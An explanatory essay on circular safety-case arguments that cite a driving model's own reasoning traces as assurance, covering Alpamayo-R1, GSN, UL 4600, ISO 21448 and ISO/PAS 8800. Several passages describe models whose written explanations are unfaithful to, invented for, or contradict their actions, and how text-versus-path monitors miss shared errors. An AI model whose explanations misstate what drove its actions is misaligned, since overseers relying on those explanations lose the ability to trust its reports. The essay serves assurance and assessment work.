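# Circularity in safety cases that cite a model's own reasoning as assurance

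## Safety cases and models that explain themselves

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The practice developed in response to industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and has since spread to defence, medical devices and road vehicles. Some machine-learning systems that now need a safety case also produce written explanations of their behaviour, and developers cite these explanations as a reason to trust the system. This argument is circular if the explanations would convince only a reader who already believes the system is reliable.

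A vision-language-action model for driving takes in camera images and outputs both text and a planned path. Suppose one is steering a car at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps onto a marked crossing 50 metres ahead, and the model fails to detect her. It writes that the road is clear and that the car will keep its speed. The path it plans holds that speed for a little over six seconds, which takes the car about 70 metres, through the crossing. An engineer who compares the text with the path finds that they agree. Both are wrong because of the same perception error, so the engineer can't tell from their agreement whether anyone is on the crossing.

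### The parts of a safety case and the people who use it

The British defence standard Def Stan 00-56 defines a safety case as an argument and evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The wording appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance. A safety case for a car on city streets in daylight therefore does not support the claim that the same car is safe on a motorway at night.

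The claim that the vehicle yields to pedestrians within its stated operating conditions needs two definitions before anyone can test it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its driving model, defines yielding as slowing or stopping to give priority to particular road users, including pedestrians. The operating conditions, which regulators call the operational design domain, are the places, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive. Any likely set of operating conditions for a city car includes a dry afternoon on a city street, so the missed pedestrian counts against the claim.

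Evidence is what someone observed or measured, such as the results of track trials with dummy pedestrians. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that the trials covered the kinds of crossing the car will meet. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, claims are "goals" and references to evidence are "solutions". A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A recorded failure to yield is a defeater for the claim, and a faulty speed sensor at the test track is a defeater for the evidence. If no dummy ever stepped out from behind a parked van, that gap is a defeater for the step from the trial results to the claim, even if the results are sound.

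Now suppose the developer adds the model's own text to the evidence, citing ten thousand crossings from the driving logs where the model wrote that it was yielding to a pedestrian and the car slowed. If the developer found those crossings by searching the text for the word "pedestrian", the sample leaves out every crossing where the model failed to notice a pedestrian, and collecting more crossings the same way would not fix this.

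The manufacturer writes the safety case, and international rules now cover this for driverless cars. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft set no numerical thresholds for performance, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so much depends on the quality of the manufacturer's argument.

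The assessor is the person or body that judges whether the safety case holds. Under the draft rules, regulatory authorities would evaluate the evidence and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a vehicle before it is sold, whereas in the United States, as Sidley explains, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A US manufacturer may therefore be the only party to have judged its argument by the time the car reaches the road, which makes a circular argument easier to miss. Taxi fleet operators, passengers and pedestrians all rely on the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and the pedestrians have not agreed to do so.

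### Kinds of self-explanation

A self-explanation is any account that a system produces of its own behaviour, either during the behaviour or after it.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before or alongside its answer or action. The sentence about the clear road is an example. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar real trace: "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." A trace written before an action can in principle influence that action.

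An explanation written after a decision cannot have influenced it. After a near miss, engineers might show the model the recorded frames and ask why the car did not brake for a pedestrian. The answer may well be correct, but the model generates it afresh using the same learned weights. If the model failed to detect the pedestrian the first time, it may fail again.

A computed attribution is usually a saliency map, a heat map that marks the parts of an image with more influence on the model's prediction. It contains no statement from the model. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists several ways to compute one: working backwards through the network from output to pixels, approximating the network locally with something simpler, or altering parts of the image and observing how the output changes.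 At the crossing, such a map might highlight the lane markings but not the pedestrian. An engineer who already knows that the pedestrian was there can learn something from the map about how the model failed. Without that knowledge, the map appears to show a car attending to its lane.

Reasoning traces attract the most interest as assurance because anyone can read them. *Alpamayo-R1* lists human-readable rationales and potential safety cross-checks at run time among the advantages of text-based reasoning. The marketing for a later NVIDIA model, Alpamayo 2 Super, goes a little further. According to a Chinese news item, TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, NVIDIA opened the model to commercial use in August 2026, and its outputs, including reasoning chains, are supposed to help developers verify driving decisions. Whether a trace can verify anything depends on how the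 model produces it.

### From camera images to text and a path

Alpamayo-R1 takes in images from several cameras at several recent moments, the car's own recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. In its experiments, NVIDIA used two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. A vision encoder divides each image into small patches and turns them into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.

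Image tokens, motion history and text then enter the model's backbone in a single sequence. The backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained for physical tasks. It generates the reasoning trace one token at a time. NVIDIA calls the trace Chain of Causation. It is meant to contain a driving decision and the features of the scene that motivate it, for example "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk."

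A separate and smaller network, the action expert, produces the path. While the backbone works through the images, the motion history and the trace, it stores intermediate results for every token at every layer. The action expert reads this store (the key-value cache). It begins with a set of random numbers and corrects them in ten steps, each of the form

new values = old values + 0.1 × v(old values, scene, trace)

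where v is the direction of correction that the network has learned to predict. At the end the numbers are 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second, and ordinary equations of motion turn these into positions and headings for the next 6.4 seconds.

One figure caption in the paper can mislead, because it describes the action expert as converting path tokens that the backbone writes after the trace. The training section is explicit that the model does not use those tokens when it drives, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) likewise describes an action expert that reads the backbone's whole store directly. This matters for a safety case because the path the car follows comes from a different network than the one that wrote the trace.

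### Why the text need not govern the path

The order of the outputs suggests that the model first makes up its mind and then acts. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) quotes a prompt that asks for the reasoning and then for the trajectory, and describes the reasoning as "correctly reflected in the trajectory generation afterwards". As an account of what the designers wanted, that is fair enough. As a statement about any particular drive, it needs evidence, since the design only makes it possible. In the notation of probability, the model's two outputs factor as

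p(trace, path | scene) = p(trace | scene) × p(path | scene, trace)

The last term allows the path to depend on the trace but does not require it. The action expert learns by imitating recorded drives. If the images and the car's recent motion are enough to predict what the human driver did, the expert can imitate well while giving the trace almost no weight, and p(path | scene, trace) is then nearly equal to p(path | scene). The trace and the path would be separate effects of the scene, as at the crossing.

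The action expert reads the results that the backbone computed and stored for the trace, not the words of the trace. The backbone attended to the images while computing these results, so they may carry information about the scene that the trace never mentions. Even an action expert that draws heavily on them may therefore not be responding to what a human reader takes the trace to mean.

The origin of the training text is another reason for caution. Human annotators wrote some of the example traces and a language model wrote most of them, using recorded drives that showed the next six seconds of driving. They could cite as causes only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision. This was a sensible guard against hindsight, but the traces are still an outsider's account of why somebody drove as they did. A model that imitates them learns to write a plausible reason for a manoeuvre,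 which may not be the reason for its own manoeuvre. NVIDIA's researchers write that after imitation training the model may invent causes that are not in the scene or write explanations that contradict its path, and they added a further stage of training that rewards agreement between explanation and path.

Other driving models connect text and path in different ways. AutoVLA generates its path as tokens in the same stream as its reasoning. ORION's planner uses an internal planning signal from the language model, not the text it emits. In OmniDrive, as Manalu and colleagues point out, the component that predicts the path does not take the reasoning as an input, so the text cannot affect the path. An assessor therefore has to find out how the particular model and version connects the two. Alpamayo 2 Edge, the small onboard model in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute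 and Latency Limits* (2026), writes reasoning only when needed, to save computation in routine driving. A street with an undetected pedestrian could easily pass for routine, and the log of any resulting accident would then contain a path but no stated reason.

### Grounding, consistency and faithfulness

Manalu and colleagues open their study with the example "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down." They take it to imply both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. A safety case must distinguish three properties that such an explanation may have or lack.

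A reasoning trace is grounded if what it says about the scene is true. If the trace mentions a pedestrian at the kerb and the object there is a postbox, the trace is ungrounded, whatever the car does next. To check this, an assessor needs to know what was in the scene but doesn't need the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which collects 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, therefore judges whether a trace is reliable without using the path.

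Reasoning-action consistency means that the action taken matches the one stated in the reasoning. If the stated action is a nudge to the left around a stopped truck but the path bends to the right, the two are inconsistent. This property is the easiest to check because it requires only the text and the path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) mentions monitors that flag or reject mismatches while the car is driving. A monitor that only compared the text with the path would not have caught the error in the missed pedestrian case.

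Reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that determined the action. Suppose the trace cites a pedestrian on the crossing, the pedestrian is there, and the car slows. The trace is grounded and consistent. But if the car slowed because the vehicle in front was braking, and would have slowed just as much at an empty crossing, the trace is unfaithful. The fault will show when there is a pedestrian and no vehicle in front. To detect it, someone has to change the images or the text and see whether the car's path changes too, because the log doesn't show what caused the car to slow.

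The literature does not use these terms uniformly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) includes in faithfulness whether the reasoning supports the proposed action. This is closer to consistency, because a text can support an action it did not help cause. The paper also reports that the training variants with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give justifications that did not fit the action, so an assessor cannot infer from good driving scores that a model's reasoning fits its actions. Assessors should also check what the researchers compared to produce any reported "faithfulness" figure.

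The trace at the crossing is consistent but not grounded. It may also be faithful, because the model treated the road as clear, the car kept its speed for that reason, and the trace records this. A more faithful model would have written the same sentence. Faithfulness is worth having, but it is not enough to show that the vehicle yields to pedestrians. That claim also depends on whether a pedestrian was there, which somebody has to establish from a source other than the model's text.

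## What GSN, UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of evidence

A developer who writes a safety case for a driving model will probably work with four documents. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to diagram the argument. UL 4600 sets criteria for the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part has failed, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components. The four are compatible, and a team's work under ISO 21448 can count towards a UL 4600 safety case. Suppose the developer offers the reasoning traces from the ten thousand logged crossings as evidence under each.

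### Drawing the argument in GSN

Engineers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Each goal is a rectangle containing one claim, written as a full sentence, and each solution is a circle. A strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. Context defines or limits a claim, for example by listing the operating conditions. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as "the cameras are clean". A justification gives the author's reason for choosing a claim or an approach. One kind of arrow runs from a goal to its support, and another runs from a goal to its context.

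In the pedestrian case, the top goal is that the vehicle yields to pedestrians within its operating conditions. A strategy could split this into two goals, detecting pedestrians and slowing for those the model detects. Track trials might then support the slowing goal, while the logged traces might support the detection goal.

A GSN solution contains no claim. SCSC requires the text in its circle to be a noun phrase, so "Reasoning traces from 10,000 crossings" is acceptable and "The traces show that the model sees pedestrians" is not. The author must put any claim about what the traces show in the goal above them. The traces directly show only that the model wrote about a pedestrian 10,000 times. The claim that the model detects pedestrians is much larger, because it also covers the crossings where the model wrote nothing. The standard's guidance calls a jump like this a leap of faith. Its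 example is a claim that a plant has defence in depth, supported only by a circle reading "Plant design", and it advises the author to insert further goals that explain the connection.

### What a software check for loops can find

GSN bans loops of support. The arrows must never lead from a goal back to itself, whether directly or through other goals, and the same ban applies to the arrows for context. Software can check this. One free program, which gsn2x's *Basic usage* documents, reads an argument from a text file, draws it and reports errors. The pedestrian argument, without its strategy and context, would look like this:

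```
G1:
  text: The vehicle yields to pedestrians
  supportedBy: [G2, G3]
G2:
  text: The model detects pedestrians at crossings
  supportedBy: [Sn1]
G3:
  text: The vehicle slows for pedestrians the model detects
  supportedBy: [Sn2]
Sn1:
  text: Reasoning traces from 10,000 crossings
Sn2:
  text: Track trials with dummy pedestrians
```

Rule C04 in gsn2x forbids circular support. G1 links to G2 and G3, G2 links to the traces, and G3 links to the trials. No path returns to its starting point, so the file passes. It also satisfies the program's other rules, since it has a single top goal, every reference leads to something and every goal has support. The only required field for an element is its text, so the file doesn't have to record who or what produced the evidence, and none of the checks that gsn2x lists covers this. The file would still pass if the developer replaced the traces with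 labels that people had drawn from a different sensor.

Suppose a reviewer asks why anyone should expect the traces to mention the pedestrians who were present. The developer adds a goal, G4, "The traces mention the pedestrians who are present", and places it under G2. If the developer's only support for G4 is that the model detects pedestrians, G4 rests on G2, the links run from G2 to G4 and back, and the file breaks rule C04. The first version of the argument also depended on the model's detection, but nobody had written the dependence down. A clean result from the program therefore shows only that the recorded links contain no loop.

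A human reviewer can look for more than loops in the drawing. SCSC's review guidance describes an argument as circular if its premises depend in some way on its conclusions. It also asks reviewers to check whether separate items of evidence are truly independent, since two of them may start from the same flawed model of the system. The trace and the path in the missed-pedestrian example have this problem, because both come from the same faulty perception. But the standard's ban on loops is binding and its advice about dependence is only guidance, so a developer can obey every rule of the notation and still present an argument that a careful reviewer would reject.

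### Arguing for confidence and recording doubts

GSN lets an author supply the missing reasoning by marking a circle or an arrow with an assurance claim point, a small solid square whose label leads to a separate argument for confidence in that item or link. SCSC illustrates the difference with a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument refers to its design documentation. A square on the document leads to an argument that the document is trustworthy, for instance that the author used the correct version. If the square is on the arrow, the argument is that the document is appropriate for this pump, which a patient may have altered since it left the factory.

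For the traces, the argument at the circle is easy to make. The developer can show that the recorder stored every word, that nobody edited the log and that the entries come from the software version under assessment. All of that could be true of the model's statement that the road was clear. At the arrow, the developer must explain why the model's text is good evidence of who was on the crossing, and an accurate log doesn't establish that.

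The pump example also covers how much a justified doubt would weaken the rest of the argument. Tests on the real pump should expose a mistake in its design document, so such a mistake matters little. But if nothing else in the safety case measures detection, a mistake in the traces matters a great deal. GSN does not require authors to add these squares, so an assessor who finds none beside a log of traces should ask for one on the arrow.

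GSN's dialectic extension lets reviewers record objections in the diagram. A dashed arrow runs from the objection to its target, and a cross marks a target that the objection defeats. Someone can also object to the objection, and if that succeeds, the original target stands again. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects the extension with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of biased safety cases. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

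Suppose a roadside camera recorded a pedestrian whom the driving model missed. A reviewer's objection to the use of the model's traces as evidence belongs on the arrow that leads to them from the claim about detection. SCSC warns against attaching it to the circle containing the traces, because evidence can be valid even when the inference from it is wrong, and the traces accurately record what the model wrote. The recording is also a direct counterexample to the claim, so the reviewer can attach a second objection there. Experts must judge how far the objections weaken the claims higher in the diagram. The words "rebut" and "undercut" need care because the standard uses them in two different senses, which SCSC promises to resolve in the next version.

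### The claim-based safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard from Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation. Developers who follow it make claims about safety and support them with arguments and evidence, but they can choose their own technology and tests. The current third edition, from March 2023, added examples for autonomous trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

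*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from the British defence standard Def Stan 00-56, and treats a vehicle as safe if the remaining risk is acceptable by the safety case's own definition. The developer therefore both defines acceptable risk and argues that the vehicle meets that definition. But in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who wrote much of UL 4600, says that developers have to follow the standard's rules when they describe why a vehicle is safe.

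Many of those rules take the form of prompt elements, long lists of things that the author must consider. The scope statement of the third edition (UL, 2023) requires the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. This obligation extends to things excluded from the operating conditions. A developer who excludes snow, for instance, must still deal with unforecast snow, perhaps by arguing that the car can stop safely in its lane and that this will rarely happen. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a developer cannot defend weak evidence by pointing out that no prompt forbids it.

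The scope statement covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, and it names test data, field reports and machine-learning training data, but not reasoning traces. Logs from cars on the road are field data in the ordinary sense, so a developer who cites them should expect to account for their bias. If the developer found the ten thousand crossings by searching for the word "pedestrian", the bias is severe. The scope also covers defects in engineering tools and tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its job. A program that scores the traces would need that kind of evidence.

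UL 4600 is more specific about perception. UL (2019) released a free voting draft whose text is almost identical to that of the first edition. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft requires a developer who claims acceptable perception to report at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that are not there). The developer may add other relevant metrics but cannot substitute them for these two. The second edition changed the requirements for sensors and object tracking (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2022), so a developer should take the exact wording from the third edition.

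Traces alone cannot supply either rate. For crossings where a pedestrian was present,

false negative rate = missed / (missed + detected)

Suppose pedestrians were present at 1,000 crossings and the model wrote about them at 970, a miss rate of 3 per cent. Suppose it also wrote about a pedestrian at 20 empty crossings. A search of the log would return 990 mentions, with no way to tell which 20 were false and no trace of the 30 misses. If the model had missed 300, the search would have returned fewer mentions, as it would have on a day with fewer pedestrians. Calculating the miss rate or the false-mention rate requires a separate record of which crossings had pedestrians.

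### Who checks a UL 4600 safety case

Conformance to UL 4600 involves both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. A member of the standard's voting panel describes the difference in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide last updated in September 2021. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. The independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly checks that the case is complete and that a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.

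The arrangement is sensible for most evidence, since the people who built a braking system know best how it might fail. It works less well for reasoning traces. A safety case that cites them can be complete and fully traceable, because the log exists and the reference leads to it. The team that built the model and chose the evidence is the first to judge the technical question of whether the log is good evidence that the car detects pedestrians. An independent assessor can and should examine that question too, but an audit that checked only completeness and traceability would not address it. Outsiders may be unable to examine it, because the developer doesn't have to publish the safety case and the assessment report gives the degree of conformance without disclosing the contents.

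### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The driving model missed the pedestrian even though the hardware had no fault, the camera delivered a usable image and the software ran as its programmers intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, which arise when the specification is incomplete or the system does not perform well enough for the task. The standard calls these causes functional insufficiencies. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in hardware and software. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) consider these two standards insufficient for highly automated vehicles. They would add UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a standard for designing and validating automated driving systems.

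ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A pedestrian on a well-lit crossing may be known and not hazardous, because the car has stopped in many tests. A pedestrian with the low sun behind her may be known and hazardous, because the engineers have seen the model miss people in that light. Someone carrying a large mirror across the road could be a hazard that nobody on the team has thought of. A brass band on the pavement may be equally unforeseen but harmless. The engineers' task is to shrink the two hazardous areas by improving the design or restricting its use where they know of a hazard, and by searching for hazards they don't know about.

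"Known" here means known to the people responsible for the car. They can learn from a reasoning trace only what the model has detected through its cameras. If image processing leaves no usable sign of the woman with the mirror, the model produces an ordinary sentence about an empty road. The trace can't show that she was missed, because the model would have had to detect her first.

Traces are useful when a failure is partial. The same object might appear in the trace as a pedestrian, then as a parked bicycle, then as a pedestrian again. From this, an engineer could discover that the model sometimes misclassifies people pushing bicycles, a previously unknown hazard that the team can then work on. Traces are therefore worth reading during development, but finding no new hazards in them is poor grounds for concluding that few unknown ones remain.

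Suppose there are 40 hazardous scenarios that the team does not know about, and the model partly detects the danger in 10 of them. Even a perfect reading of the traces can reveal at most those 10, because the traces from the other 30 look normal. Those 30 are also likely to include some of the worst cases, since a car that is unsure whether an object is a pedestrian or a bicycle might slow down, but one that detects no sign of a pedestrian has no reason to.

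A model may also detect something that its trace omits. In Alpamayo-R1, the path may reflect a pedestrian whom the text never mentions, so the car might still slow for her. An engineer who treated the trace as a record of detections would therefore count some detected pedestrians as missed and some nonexistent ones as detected.

### AI components in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the newest of the four. ISO published it in December 2024 and already plans to revise it. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full international standard. The document applies to AI in series-production road vehicles and covers the risk from inadequate outputs (such as a failure to report a pedestrian), systematic errors and random hardware errors. It concentrates on machine learning in general and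 does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

The clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 follow the life of an AI system, from deriving safety requirements, choosing an architecture and preparing data to verification, validation and safety analysis. The work continues after the cars are on the road. ISO's published contents list includes periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. Traces go out of date quickly under this process, because once the manufacturer retrains the model, the ten thousand crossings are evidence of how the old version wrote and drove. The developer then has to show that they are still relevant to the new version. SCSC gives the same warning about test evidence from earlier versions of software.

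A separate clause deals with assurance arguments, which link evidence about an AI system to a claim about its safety. Its headings cover the context of the argument, categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and evaluation of the argument. The heading "Categories of evidence" does not by itself make a reasoning trace acceptable. A developer who relies on this clause should quote the category in the safety case and explain why a trace belongs in it, so that the assessor can challenge a specific claim.

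Developers may also want to present traces as evidence of explainability, a system's ability to explain its behaviour in a way people can understand. The word does not appear in ISO's abstract or in the headings of the first fourteen clauses. The abstract refers more generally to safety-related properties that can help to build a convincing claim. Even if an assessor accepts explainability as one of these properties, the traces would support a claim about how well people can follow the model's account. In the example of the missed pedestrian, the account was very easy to follow but did not make the pedestrian any safer.

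ISO also states that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. This affects any developer who has a second language model read the ten thousand traces and mark the ones that match the car's path. The second model never drives a car, but its marking errors could put false figures into the safety case. UL 4600 covers tool qualification, so a developer who uses both documents can argue under UL 4600 that the second model should be trusted.

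### Where the law requires a safety case

None of these documents is law in itself. UL 4600 is voluntary, and an ISO document binds a manufacturer only if a law or contract refers to it. The UN regulation of June 2026 makes the safety case central to approval, so a manufacturer needs one in the countries that apply it. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. It calls for safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the application procedure to regulations, including whether a manufacturer must submit a safety case and what it must contain.

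## Deciding what the reasoning is cited for and whether the support is circular

An assessor who finds reasoning traces in a safety case has to judge whether they support the claim above them. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks assessors should use logic to judge the steps from claim to claim, and epistemology, the study of what justifies a belief, to judge the evidence at the bottom of the argument. Circular support can arise in both parts. A program such as gsn2x can find some of it among the claims, but the assessor has to look for it in the evidence by hand.

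### A procedure in three steps

The assessor starts by writing down the exact claim that the reasoning is cited to support. A developer who cites traces for "transparency" or "trust" hasn't yet made a testable claim. The Alpamayo-R1 trace "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" could be cited to show that the model wrote those words, that a pedestrian was in the crosswalk, that the car stopped, that it stopped for the pedestrian, or that cars running this model yield to pedestrians. Only the first claim follows from the log alone.

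Ordinary safety cases also often cite evidence that doesn't support the claim. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two of them checked three industrial safety cases for faulty reasoning. They counted 29 fallacies in the argument for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, and 16 of these were uses of the wrong reasons. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of its four premises stated only that someone had specified parts of the training.

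Next, the assessor traces the evidence back to its source, and continues if that source is also a product of the model. A developer might report that the traces matched the scene at 98 per cent of crossings, which requires someone or something to have labelled what each scene contained. If people labelled the scenes from a laser scanner's record, the tracing stops with the people and the scanner. If another language model labelled them by reading the driving model's text, the figure shows only that the labels agree with the text they came from. The assessor should trace the choice of crossings in the same way.

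Finally, the assessor asks whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* imagines a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester is a ladies' man and his stories are all true, but the king learns nothing from them, because he would have heard equally good stories either way. Similarly, a developer who searches a log for sentences about yielding to pedestrians could find them whether or not the safety claim is true.

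Titelbaum calls an inquiry a no-lose investigation if the investigator begins without justification for a claim, knows in advance that the inquiry will not justify the opposite, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation. An assessor can apply this idea before seeing any results by asking the developer which log entries would count against the claim. A long run of successes is not suspicious in itself. If a car stops for a dummy in each of 500 track trials, all the evidence is favourable, but the car could have hit the dummy in any trial.

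### Four faults that look alike

An argument contains a loop when a claim supports itself through other claims. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) forbids loops, and software detects them if the author has drawn every link.

A premise can also restate the conclusion in other words. Greenwell and colleagues sort 33 fallacies into eight groups, and their circular reasoning group contains circular arguments and circular definitions. In a circular argument, the author repeats the claim as a premise. A developer might support "The model detects pedestrians at crossings" with "The model perceives people on crossings accurately". A program that looks for loops would miss this because the two boxes have different names and texts. In a circular definition, the author defines a key term so that the claim is trivially true. If the safety case defines a relevant pedestrian as one whom the model's reasoning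 identifies as affecting the drive, the model detects every relevant pedestrian by definition. This definition excludes the woman whom the model missed at 40 km/h. Defining relevance by distance and direction of travel would include her.

The two reviewers found no circular arguments among the fallacies they counted in the three safety cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because they were studying the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and they often disagreed. In the European airspace argument, one marked 15 fallacies and the other marked 18, but only four were the same, partly because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated fault after its first few appearances. The taxonomy also has no entry for reliance on an unproven source or for an error shared by the evidence and the system, which are more likely faults in an argument from reasoning traces.

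Epistemic circularity is the use of a source to show that the same source is reliable. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) distinguishes it from logical circularity, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. Alston's example is a list of beliefs that people formed from the evidence of their senses, each with a note on whether the belief was true. If 97 per cent were true, the list seems to show that the senses are reliable. The argument is not logically circular, because that conclusion is not in the list. It is epistemically circular, because whoever wrote the notes had to look, listen or read an instrument to check each belief, and so relied on the senses.

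The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a more everyday case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she doesn't know that it is reliable. When the gauge reads "F", she believes that the tank is full. She then compares the reading with this belief and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same on other days, at other fuel levels. Eventually the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable, although she has never checked the tank any other way.

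A developer does the same thing as Roxanne if they read "pedestrian on the crossing" in a trace, enter a pedestrian in the record of the scene, and then score the trace as correct against that record. Any model would score 100 per cent on this test, including one that wrote the sentence at random.

A more direct method is to ask the model whether it is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines Raymond, a visitor to an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes, although a knave would have given the same answer. Few developers would submit a model's statement that it never misses a pedestrian, because the flaw is obvious. But Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that the fault in Raymond's method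 has little to do with the question he asked, because nobody is justified in trusting a source on any matter without some prior reason to think it reliable. If Barnett is right, an assessor who would reject "I am a reliable model" as evidence should also reject "The road is clear" when nothing else supports it.

An error can also affect both the system and the evidence about it, even when the source of that evidence has a good, independently established record. A developer might check the driving model with another company's pedestrian detector, which laboratories have tested thoroughly against human observers, so the case for the detector's reliability doesn't depend on its own output. But if the detector uses the car's own camera, low sun on the lens can hide the same woman from both the model and the detector at once.

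Rushby describes a shared dependence of this kind in the Boeing 737 MAX. A system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the air was striking the wing at too steep an angle. The original design also required an accelerometer to register a high load before MCAS acted. Boeing later dropped that condition, so one faulty sensor could trigger the system in routine flight, which seems to have happened in both fatal crashes. As far as anyone knows, the software followed its requirements. An engineer who compared its commands with its input would have found that they agreed, as the trace and the path did at the crossing.

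Identifying the fault correctly matters because the repairs differ. A loop needs support from outside it, a restated premise needs evidence or a better definition, and an unproven source needs to be checked against another source. If the danger is a shared error, the other source must also fail for different reasons. A second camera on the same bumper would guard against a broken lens but not against sun glare, which would affect both cameras.

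### The reliabilist defence

Roxanne's method has a respectable defence in reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. The version in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* adds that the believer must not have a defeater for the belief. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank are justified. Her eyesight is reliable too, and so is generalising from many cases, so her conclusion seems justified as well. Vogel took this result as a reason to reject reliabilism.

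Alston accepts a similar result for the senses. If people needed a justified belief that their senses were reliable before they could trust them, they would also need a justified belief about the senses and that first belief together, and so on without end. At some point, using a suitable source has to be enough. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model detects pedestrians could be justified in believing that it does based on its traces.

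The regress is a serious problem for Alston's opponents, but an assessor does not have to solve it. A safety case has to convince somebody who has not yet accepted its conclusion, and Alston concedes that an epistemically circular argument cannot rationally do this, because anyone who really doubts the source will also doubt the premises. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston adds that a believer in crystal balls could make the same defence by arguing that if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. Similarly, an assessor judging one good driving model and one bad one could receive equally favourable traces for both.

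The condition about defeaters weakens the defence further once independent tests begin. If a roadside camera records a pedestrian the model missed, the assessor has a specific reason to doubt the traces, and more traces from the same model can't remove it.

Alston was also defending the senses, which may have no outside check, since any test of them ends with somebody looking at something. A driving model can be checked from outside, because people can stand at the crossing and count, much as Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank. Their counts depend on human eyesight, but the developer and the assessor both already trust it, so a count can settle a disagreement between them.

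### Six uses of a reasoning trace

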